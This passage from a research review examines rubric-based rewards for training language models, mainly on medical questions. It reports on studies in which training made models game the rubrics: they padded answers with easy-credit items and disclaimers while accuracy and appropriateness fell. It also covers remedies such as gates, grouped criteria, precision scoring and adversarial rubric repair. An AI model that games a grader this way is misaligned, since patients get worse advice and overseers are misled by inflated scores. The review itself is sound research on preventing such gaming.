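A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after rubric training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

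The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training.

| Quality | Change on RubricHub questions | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
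| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the RubricHub questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and this alone could account for the lower correctness rating. Judges were instructed to base that rating on the number of wrong claims, not the share of claims that were wrong, giving a 5 to an answer with one or two wrong claims and a 3 to an answer with three or four.

As the model met more of the presence-based criteria for a question, it tended to make more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were wrong barely changed (−0.01). A patient would still read more false statements in the longer answer.

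The instructions also told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it accounts for some of the judges' preference for the untrained model.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical training with a different judge and found an even larger reversal. Coverage rose from 22.6 to 35.7 per cent, while the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6 to 25.5 per cent. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers in only 3.1 per cent of comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues had run each version only once, so their result could have been an accident of training, but the second study makes that unlikely. However, both groups used the same starting model, rubric collection and instructions for judging without a rubric.

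### What the points reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encourage padding. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. The table shows how often the model met each kind before and after training with the strong judge.

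| What earns the credit | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Listing several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Making a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Giving a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Making no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
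| Leaving out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Overall, training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but slightly lowered the share of other criteria it met, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. This imbalance makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong.

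The model also has no access to the rubric during training, so it scores best by including whatever the rubric might contain. A side experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues supports this. The untrained model scored about 75 per cent with the panel when it was given the medical rubric before answering, and 25 per cent without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 38 per cent. The rubric also gives away some of the facts, but the model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, so it largely had to learn which points to expect.

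Even doctors don't typically write answers that meet most of a rubric's criteria. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 Chinese medical cases, and other physicians graded each answer against 30 criteria. The average answer met only 34 per cent of them, while leading language models met between 40 and 52 per cent on the whole benchmark. The comparison is rough because a model graded the models' answers, and the physicians may have written briefly. But it suggests that a model rewarded for coverage will learn to write much more than a doctor would.

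Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They also suggest that the effects were smaller on HealthBench because its criteria are better balanced, with 76.1 per cent of the weight for including things and 22.5 per cent for avoiding them. The balance of the criteria can't explain the smaller changes in ratings, because the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria and these judges didn't see them. The ratings probably changed less because of the questions, since the model's answers to them became only 1.7 times as long.

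Ryu and colleagues tested two simple corrections. Giving more weight to criteria about what an answer should avoid raised the trained model's win rate in comparisons from 3.1 to 8.5 per cent. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one for correctness and one for leaving out anything unnecessary, raised it only to 4.3 per cent. With either correction, the answers were still more than three times as long as before training.

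So the low weight on criteria about what to avoid doesn't fully explain the problem. Missing penalties may still be the cause, because the extra weight may have been too small, and Gunjal and colleagues had also found that general criteria worked less well than specific ones. A reward that scored precision separately, sentence by sentence, worked much better.

### Whether adding up the points is to blame

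*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it mainly to the weighted sum. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics. They then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its HealthBench answers for coverage, using the criteria written for each conversation, and for appropriateness, using the consensus criteria, which played no part in training.

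Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid wordy emergency advice that could distract someone from seeking care.

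The argument about the sum starts from the expected reward:

expected score = sum of (points × probability of meeting the criterion) / total points

A hypothetical rubric awards 10 points for a correct emergency referral and 2 points for each of 20 simple reminders, such as drinking enough water. If the model raises its chance of giving the referral from 50 to 70 per cent, its expected score rises by 4 percentage points. If it raises its chance of including each reminder from 20 to 80 per cent, its expected score rises by 48 percentage points. An answer with every reminder but no referral scores 80 per cent, while one with only the referral scores 20 per cent.

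The researchers tested whether real rubrics create this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that no criterion called for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
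| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the topic of a criterion | −0.4 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer that lost its most important advice but added the name of one item would score about six points higher. The largest gain came from material that no criterion called for, which is puzzling because such material shouldn't earn credit. It may have met some criteria by accident, or the judge may have rewarded general relevance, as the judges in Mahmoud's study sometimes did.

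The researchers also scored the edited answers with the same criteria in groups, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3), but removing the key advice lowered it no more than before (−0.8). This may be because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had little credit to lose. The edits are therefore better evidence that summing the criteria rewards easy additions than that it penalizes a missed decision too little.

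### Changing the sum and leaving the criteria alone

The same researchers then trained models on the same medical prompts with several variations of the reward. They changed the wording of the criteria only in the last row. Each figure is an average of three runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
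| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from a judge who reads all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Sum, with an added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

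Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly more appropriate. Grouping the criteria instead of summing them made answers more appropriate while barely shortening them. Length therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods. But the answers under the halved limit still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length, so the test doesn't show what would happen at a normal length. The strong penalty kept answers to about 4,100 characters and preserved most of their appropriateness, but prevented most of the gain in coverage.

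Grouping the criteria provides the best evidence against summing their scores, because it left their wording unchanged. It recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall mark recovered slightly more, but it also lets the judge penalise padding or errors that no criterion mentions. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results from an overall mark. Neither change brought appropriateness close to its original level, and the paper's proposed remedy, which adds a failure condition to each group, reached only 36.8.

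Summing rubric points also doesn't explain by itself why appropriateness fell. The right decision still adds points, so a model scores highest by giving the decision and all the reminders. The answer gets worse only if the extra material does harm that the rubric doesn't count, such as making the referral hard to notice. The score then rises anyway, because the reminders add points and the rubric has no penalty for the harm.

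The last row of the table supports this combined explanation. The researchers added a criterion to the ordinary sum that required the answer to address the question, stay within scope and suit the user, and this helped about as much as grouping did. Adding the same criterion to the overall mark raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1, so the two changes seem to correct partly different faults.

The paper doesn't count this as part of its remedy, because the added criterion closely resembles the consensus criteria used for testing. The added criterion also carried as much weight as an average group of ordinary criteria, which may explain why it helped more than the general criteria Ryu and colleagues tried.

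Mahmoud's results by type of criterion also suggest that the model learned to score easy points. Safety disclaimers rose by 35 percentage points and topic mentions by 23, while specific statements, which usually require more knowledge, rose by 13.

### How much worse the answers were

The size of the measured decline depends on which model judges the answers. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna's scores were lower throughout and fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores fell with all three judges, but none of the three studies had physicians judge the trained models' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), and it did worst on criteria about whether an answer had the right level of detail.

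Appropriateness also differs from accuracy. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test with known answers, training with the weighted sum lowered the smaller model's score from 65.2 to 62.6 per cent and left a larger version almost unchanged (69.0 to 68.9). Training on scientific rubrics raised the two versions' scores on GPQA-Diamond by 3.6 and 6.9 points. The models had lost little knowledge, but they had become worse at selecting what to say and making the important part easy to find.

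These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about persuasive error. Mahmoud's weak judge accepted claims that an answer didn't make, which is close to persuasive error. But nobody tested whether people believed the extra false statements in the longer answers, and people might dislike those answers as much as the judges without a rubric did.

The models in these comparisons were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only for credit that the panel rejected. That credit rose in much the same way. Shan and Shao report that the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, use rubric-like criteria in training but have published only part of their methods.

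### Subjects where answers did not get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers training with the weighted sum in science, general dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether an answer puts the main request first, suits the user, omits unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often they preferred the untrained model's answers, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

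| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved on every measure, even though its rubrics rewarded added material almost as much as the medical rubrics did (18.9 points against 22.7). A weighted sum that rewards additions therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers don't know why writing was different. Perhaps extra detail often improves a story or an essay, but makes the decision harder in medical advice.

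The two judges gave opposite verdicts on science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. GPT-5.4's verdicts in the other two studies fell in between. Without a rubric, it preferred the trained science model in about 38 per cent of comparisons. Mahmoud's figure is for the model trained with the strong judge.

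Answers in science were also less likely to earn points by merely naming an item from the rubric, because many criteria required a derivation or a specific result. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. But the science rubrics also had only about 7 or 8 criteria per question, some of them penalties, compared with roughly 30 positive criteria in the other subjects. The smaller decline in science could be due to the subject or to the design of its rubrics.

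## Scoring rules that stop manner from offsetting error

Researchers have proposed several scoring rules to stop a model from offsetting its errors or padding its answers with easy points. These rules can rank the same answers quite differently.

Suppose a patient's symptoms call for urgent care. The rubric gives 5 points for saying so and 1 point for each of six minor items, such as a reminder to drink water, for a total of 11. The table compares four invented answers. Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and needed.

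| Answer | Precision | Weighted sum | Gate on the advice | Two groups | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the advice and one minor item, briefly | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B: all six minor items, no advice, padded | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| C: the advice and all six minor items, padded | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| D: all six minor items, no advice, briefly | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

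The weighted sum gives A and B the same score, 6/11. A gate on the advice leaves A at 6/11 and reduces B to 0. The grouped score awards 6 points only if an answer contains both the advice and the minor item that A met, and 5 points only if it contains all of the other five. This gives A 6/11 and B 5/11. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage, 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage), is low whenever either is low. It gives A 0.71 and B 0.39.

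The gate and the groups both rank A above B, but they give full marks to C, in which seven sentences out of ten are wrong or unnecessary. The harmonic mean scores A well above C, but it doesn't separate A from D, which lacks any advice to seek care. Using the gate and the harmonic mean together would give A 0.71, C 0.46, and B and D zero, which is probably how a doctor would rank them.

### Making one criterion decisive

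Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a Huawei system on questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and

reward = gate × weighted sum of the criteria's scores

The gate is 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1.

A penalty is weaker than a gate because other points can outweigh it. The HealthBench answer with the dangerous dose still scored 60 per cent after its penalty, but a gate would have reduced its score to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), another method for questions about images, uses such a gate. If the judge confirms that an answer contains a listed mistake, the answer loses the credit for its conclusion and for every positive criterion.

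The Huawei model's average score on 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training questions, than that of a model rewarded only for correct final answers. The gate was one of several changes, so it may account for little of this gain.

Gates did worse than an ordinary weighted sum in another experiment. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, identified which rubric criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the evidence being right. They then trained models with the weighted sum, a gate that cancelled a criterion's points when its prerequisite failed, and a softer rule that only reduced those points. On HealthBench the weighted sum scored 56.7, the gate 54.6 and the softer rule 62.9. The order was the same on tests of writing and law, and with a second model.

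Under the softer rule, a criterion with one prerequisite keeps this share of its credit:

q + (1 − q) × λ

q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit a dependent item keeps if the answer doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for weak dependencies and 0.2 for strong ones. If the six minor items in the example depended strongly on the urgent-care advice, answer B would score 1.2/11, or 0.11, instead of 0. With the same λ, if the judge were only 80 per cent sure that answer A contained the advice, A's minor item would keep 84 per cent of its credit.

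Lv and colleagues regard hard gates as brittle because judges make mistakes. Suppose an answer meets five essential criteria, and the judge recognises each one 90 per cent of the time. The answer will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time the gate will remove all the points it earned. The Huawei system was less exposed to this problem because many of its criteria had a fixed answer, such as a time or an option letter, that a program could check. Its judge model also judged 95 per cent of criteria correctly on a separate test. HealthBench itself adds up points, so preventing failures with a gate may raise its scores only a little.

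A gate therefore seems best suited to a few criteria that a judge can check reliably. The bicarbonate dose is a good candidate because a judge only has to compare the recommended figure with the reference answer.

### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric, the remedy proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training begins. Then

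reward = total weight of the groups in which every criterion is met / total weight of all groups

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If a criterion describes something to avoid, an answer meets it by avoiding it.

In one training question, someone who has been in a car accident asks what could be causing their neck and abdominal pain. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric combines them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the likely tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group fail. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it says.

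Failure clauses can cover faults that no criterion mentions. Adding a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers barely changed the ordinary reward, but it lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points out of 100.

Grouping also makes isolated easy points less valuable. In the urgent-care example, suppose a model includes each of the five grouped minor items half the time, independently of the others. If it learns to include one of them every time, its expected score rises by 4.5 percentage points under the weighted sum but only 1.4 under the grouped score. The same improvement would raise the grouped score by 23 points if the model already included the other four every time.

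The table shows results for the smaller of the two medical models. The last two rows show results with an added moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.01).

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
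| ProRubric with an added criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| Weighted sum, moderate penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric, moderate penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric recovered more than a third of the appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, and its coverage was higher. The ProRubric model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about half as much text as the model trained on the weighted sum, and met both of the physicians' criteria that the other model failed. Adding the moderate penalty to ProRubric kept most of the original appropriateness and nearly half of the gain in coverage. The same penalty barely improved appropriateness when added to the weighted sum.

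But ProRubric's answers remained much less appropriate than the untrained model's and three times as long. Two AI judges compared the answers without a rubric and disagreed about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 80 per cent, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

ProRubric stops easy points from making up for a missed decision within the same group, but it still adds the groups' points together, which probably explains much of the remaining problem. An answer to the car-accident question that failed the emergency group and passed the other three would score 75 per cent.

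The strict rule that every criterion must hold may not matter much. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3 for appropriateness, and the single overall mark did about as well. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

The main drawback of strict grouping is that it makes the reward sparse, which became clear when all the criteria were put into one group. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average. If all the answers get the same score, the question provides no training signal. With one group, this happened for about two-thirds of the questions sampled in training. Appropriateness was about the same as with several groups (36.9), but coverage fell to 33.5.

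A copy of the model trained without reinforcement learning scored higher on appropriateness than those trained with any of these rewards. The researchers trained it to imitate published answers, each of which had scored highest of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. So choosing answers by rubric score didn't harm appropriateness the way optimising the score did. However, imitation lowered the model's score on the medical exam questions in MedQA from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent, whereas the model trained with ProRubric scored 65.1.

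### Scoring every sentence

FORK, which Ryu and colleagues published in October 2026, adds precision to the reward. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It discards headings and greetings and keeps the original wording, except for replacing an occasional pronoun so that each unit makes sense alone.

The judge model then decides which sentences the answer needed. For each criterion, the judge lists the sentences that help meet it, and FORK divides one credit equally among them. If three sentences give the right bicarbonate dose, for example, each gets a third of the credit. A sentence can earn credit from several criteria. The judge sets a minimum credit for each answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. It can set the minimum lower when the question calls for a long list. The judge is also instructed to reject sentences that only repeat an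 earlier point.

Separately, the judge decides whether each sentence is correct, using its own knowledge. A sentence that makes several claims is incorrect if any of them is wrong. The judge can also mark a claim as uncertain if it can't confirm it or if the wording overstates the evidence. A sentence counts towards precision only if it passes both checks, and the reward is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

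At β = 1 the formula is the harmonic mean, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. In the urgent-care example, the padded answer C would outscore the brief answer A at β = 2, by 0.68 to 0.60. This β is unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several simpler rewards. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

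| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with general criteria for correctness and necessity | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Coverage, with heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
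| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

FORK achieved win rates of 68.0 and 74.1 per cent, compared with 10.6 and 22.1 per cent for the version of the coverage reward that added criteria during training. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes the lower figures to the original coverage reward, which did even worse.

The coverage-only model's answers averaged 9,195 characters, compared with 3,533 for FORK's. In one example, it answered a question about coughs and allergies, ended with "Stay well!", and then began answering again several times.

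General criteria for correctness and necessity probably helped so little because they apply to the whole answer. If the model removes one of six errors, the answer is still judged to contain errors, so the model earns nothing for the improvement. FORK raises the reward each time the model corrects or leaves out a wrong sentence.

Training on the judge's overall preference produced a win rate almost as high as FORK's, but the resulting model covered much less of the rubric. This reward also closely resembled the test, since both compared the model's answers with the untrained model's. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions, FORK won 84.8 per cent of comparisons on RubricHub and overall preference won 80.8 per cent, but overall preference was slightly ahead on HealthBench (89.4 against 88.6 per cent). FORK's main advantage over this simpler reward is therefore its better coverage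 of the rubric.

FORK didn't make the model more accurate than it was before training. GPT-5.4 rated the untrained model's factual correctness at 4.90 out of 7, the coverage-only model's at 3.77 and FORK's at 4.81. FORK's answers won mainly because they were more complete and safer than the untrained model's and avoided the errors that coverage training had added.

FORK also raised the win rate in science on RubricHub, from 38.6 per cent for coverage alone to 61.5 per cent. On ResearchQA, where questions call for a broad survey of the research, it raised the win rate from 16.1 to 67.1 per cent but lowered coverage from 64.4 to 58.9.

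### Changing the rubric during training

A model can exploit a rubric more easily when it is fixed, because the same tricks earn points at every training step. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this with Rubric Dropout. At each step they randomly left out some of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and scored all the answers to a question on the remaining criteria. A trick such as opening every answer with a bulleted list then earns points only some of the time.

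A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers on questions from outside the training set. For the largest model, the average score late in medical training was 28.2 per cent with the full rubric and 30.1 per cent when half the criteria were left out. In science, the scores were 50.4 and 57.4 per cent. The best score reached during training was about the same either way.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Leaving out 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a worse result than leaving out none, perhaps because too few remained to represent a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also gave a worse result than making no change.

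Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout does not make an important criterion decisive. If it randomly removes half the criteria in the urgent-care example, answer A beats answer B whenever the advice remains in the rubric and loses otherwise. The researchers suggest that future versions could exempt essential criteria from dropout.

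Other methods add new criteria as the model changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds them by comparing pairs of answers during training, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, this method gave the highest coverage of any reward, but the answers were still padded and usually lost to the untrained model's. New criteria that mostly reward more content can't be expected to shorten answers.

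*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, also adds negative criteria for bad habits that appear during training. When its model began to include irrelevant computer code, new criteria penalised this and the habit became less common. This method doesn't require predicting every fault in advance, but a person or model must recognise a fault before a criterion can be added for it.

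Criteria that every answer already meets give the training algorithm nothing to learn from. *RARE* (2026) replaces them with checks for the remaining differences between answers, and keeps the number of criteria and the maximum score the same.

Changing the rubric also requires more calls to the judge model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) estimates that its method needs about 80 calls per training step, compared with 40 for online rubrics and 32 for a fixed rubric. Rubric Dropout needs no extra calls.

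### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model attacks a rubric and another repairs it. The attacker writes a bad answer that should still meet every criterion. For instance, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

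An attack succeeds only if one judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. The repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

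The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7 per cent.

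The researchers then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage held on measures that adjust for length and formatting, so longer or tidier answers don't fully explain it. But these measures are based on a judge's general preferences and don't show that the models made fewer factual errors.

This repair would help with only one fault in the urgent-care example. Answer C gets full marks despite its errors, so it would count as a successful attack, and the repair model could add criteria to catch those errors. Answer B already loses points for leaving out the advice, so it wouldn't count as an attack, and its tie with answer A could remain. Every criterion in these repaired rubrics has the same weight, which makes such ties more likely.

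### Caution and the judge's knowledge

A model can raise its precision by leaving out anything the judge might doubt. FORK's instructions list a very specific figure and a rare drug interaction as examples of claims that a judge may have to mark as uncertain. Precision counts only correct sentences, so a true but obscure warning would presumably help a model's score no more than an invented one.

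A plain average of precision and coverage makes this worse. An answer consisting of one accurate reminder to drink water would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/11. Its average would be 0.55, ahead of the padded answer B at 0.42, although its harmonic mean would be only 0.17. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model on the plain average, its coverage fell to 26.2, compared with 32.5 when they trained on the harmonic mean.

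Gates and failure clauses could encourage a different kind of caution. If an answer loses all credit for failing to recommend urgent care, a model that can't tell which patients need it may learn to recommend it to everyone. The ProRubric and FORK papers don't report how often their models gave this advice needlessly.

All these methods also depend on how well the judge can recognize errors. Ryu and colleagues chose their training judge by comparing its verdicts on 40 answers with the majority verdicts of three leading models. The correlation was 0.70 for whether a sentence was correct and 0.53 for whether the answer needed that sentence. A judge that accepted the bicarbonate formula's result as the right dose for the first four hours would mark every sentence of the 780 mEq answer as correct.

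Even if the judge marks the dose as wrong, precision might fall only slightly, because FORK weights every sentence equally. A ten-sentence answer whose other nine sentences were correct and needed would still have a precision of 0.9. A gate on the dose would reduce the score to zero, but only if the rubric's writer knew the right dose. None of these scoring rules will correct a mistake that the rubric and the judge share.

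## Giving raters the means to check accuracy

A rater who doesn't know the right dose of bicarbonate will misapply even a rule that gives the dose top priority. Developers can try to fix this by improving what raters know, or by checking accuracy in a way that doesn't rely on their judgement.

### Separate ratings for correctness and manner

The easiest change is to ask raters to score correctness and manner separately, so that those who like an answer's tone can record that in the manner score. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark individual errors separately, but manner still affected their marks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in assertive answers and wrongly judged assertive or complex answers to be less repetitive, although anyone can find repetition by rereading. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters would partly solve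 the problem, but they didn't test this.

A developer could have experts check a sample of answers and use the results to correct the ratings. Crowdworkers missed a larger share of the errors in assertive answers, so this correction would make it fairer to compare an assertive model with a cautious one. But training needs a score for each answer, and the correction wouldn't identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

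Labelling instructions can also specify which quality raters should put first when two conflict. When OpenAI collected the training data for InstructGPT, it told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, since those were what it really cared about. The contractors also marked whether an answer made things up, but OpenAI trained the reward model on their rankings instead.

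An instruction to put truthfulness first changes how much an error counts once a rater has noticed it. A rater given that instruction could still choose the 780 mEq answer, because its arithmetic is correct.

### Evidence and time

Evidence helps only if raters have time to use it. Wen's readers had the full passage but only three minutes to search it. Each task had a single time limit, so the study can't show how many more errors the readers would have caught in ten minutes. Reward models can read much faster, and in the re-run of that study, accuracy rose by more than 20 points when the reward model had the full passage.

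In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with and without sources. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on real users' factual questions. In one version, the reward was a judge's score for overall quality. In another, a judge compared the answer with web passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Before training, sources did not support 61.9 per cent of the claims in the model's long answers. Training on marks for overall quality raised this to 65.4 per cent, while training on a check against sources lowered it to 37.5 per cent. The two judges also assessed different things, so access to sources may not explain the whole difference. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the overall mark by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

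Having sources did not by itself stop the judge from rewarding manner. When the researchers asked the same judge to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of looking for any contradiction, the model learned to exploit the judge's bias towards certain styles, so manner again influenced a correctness rating.

Results also depend on which sources the rater gets. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked claims in biographies against web searches and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. A true claim that the sources don't cover counts the same as a false one.

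### What specialists add

Specialists can recognise errors that lay raters can't, but they disagree with each other, as physicians often did on HealthBench. Two of Amatya's co-authors independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78 per cent.

Several opinions are better than one if the specialists make different mistakes. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time, at three times the cost. Extra opinions won't catch a mistake that all the specialists share, such as an outdated dose they all learned.

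Expert checking is too expensive for most training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov, et al., 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. The paper's small experiment used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so checking every answer once by hand would have cost about $64,000.

Developers can instead ask experts for a small number of judgements and reuse them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites users' questions before a search. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning. Their method then compares the rubric's scores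 with held-back expert grades before using the rubric in training.

The model was trained on both the rubric score and a measure of whether the search found the answer. It found the answer among the top three passages up to 6 per cent more often than models trained on success or failure alone.

This is weak evidence for the value of expertise. The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and part of the reward checked for those answers, so it didn't test a subject that only an expert can judge. The combined reward also distinguished between rewrites of the same question in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for the simple reward, and this finer grading alone could explain the gain.

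Experts may be most useful for writing reference answers, because Gunjal's model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when the model had expert reference answers to work from.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

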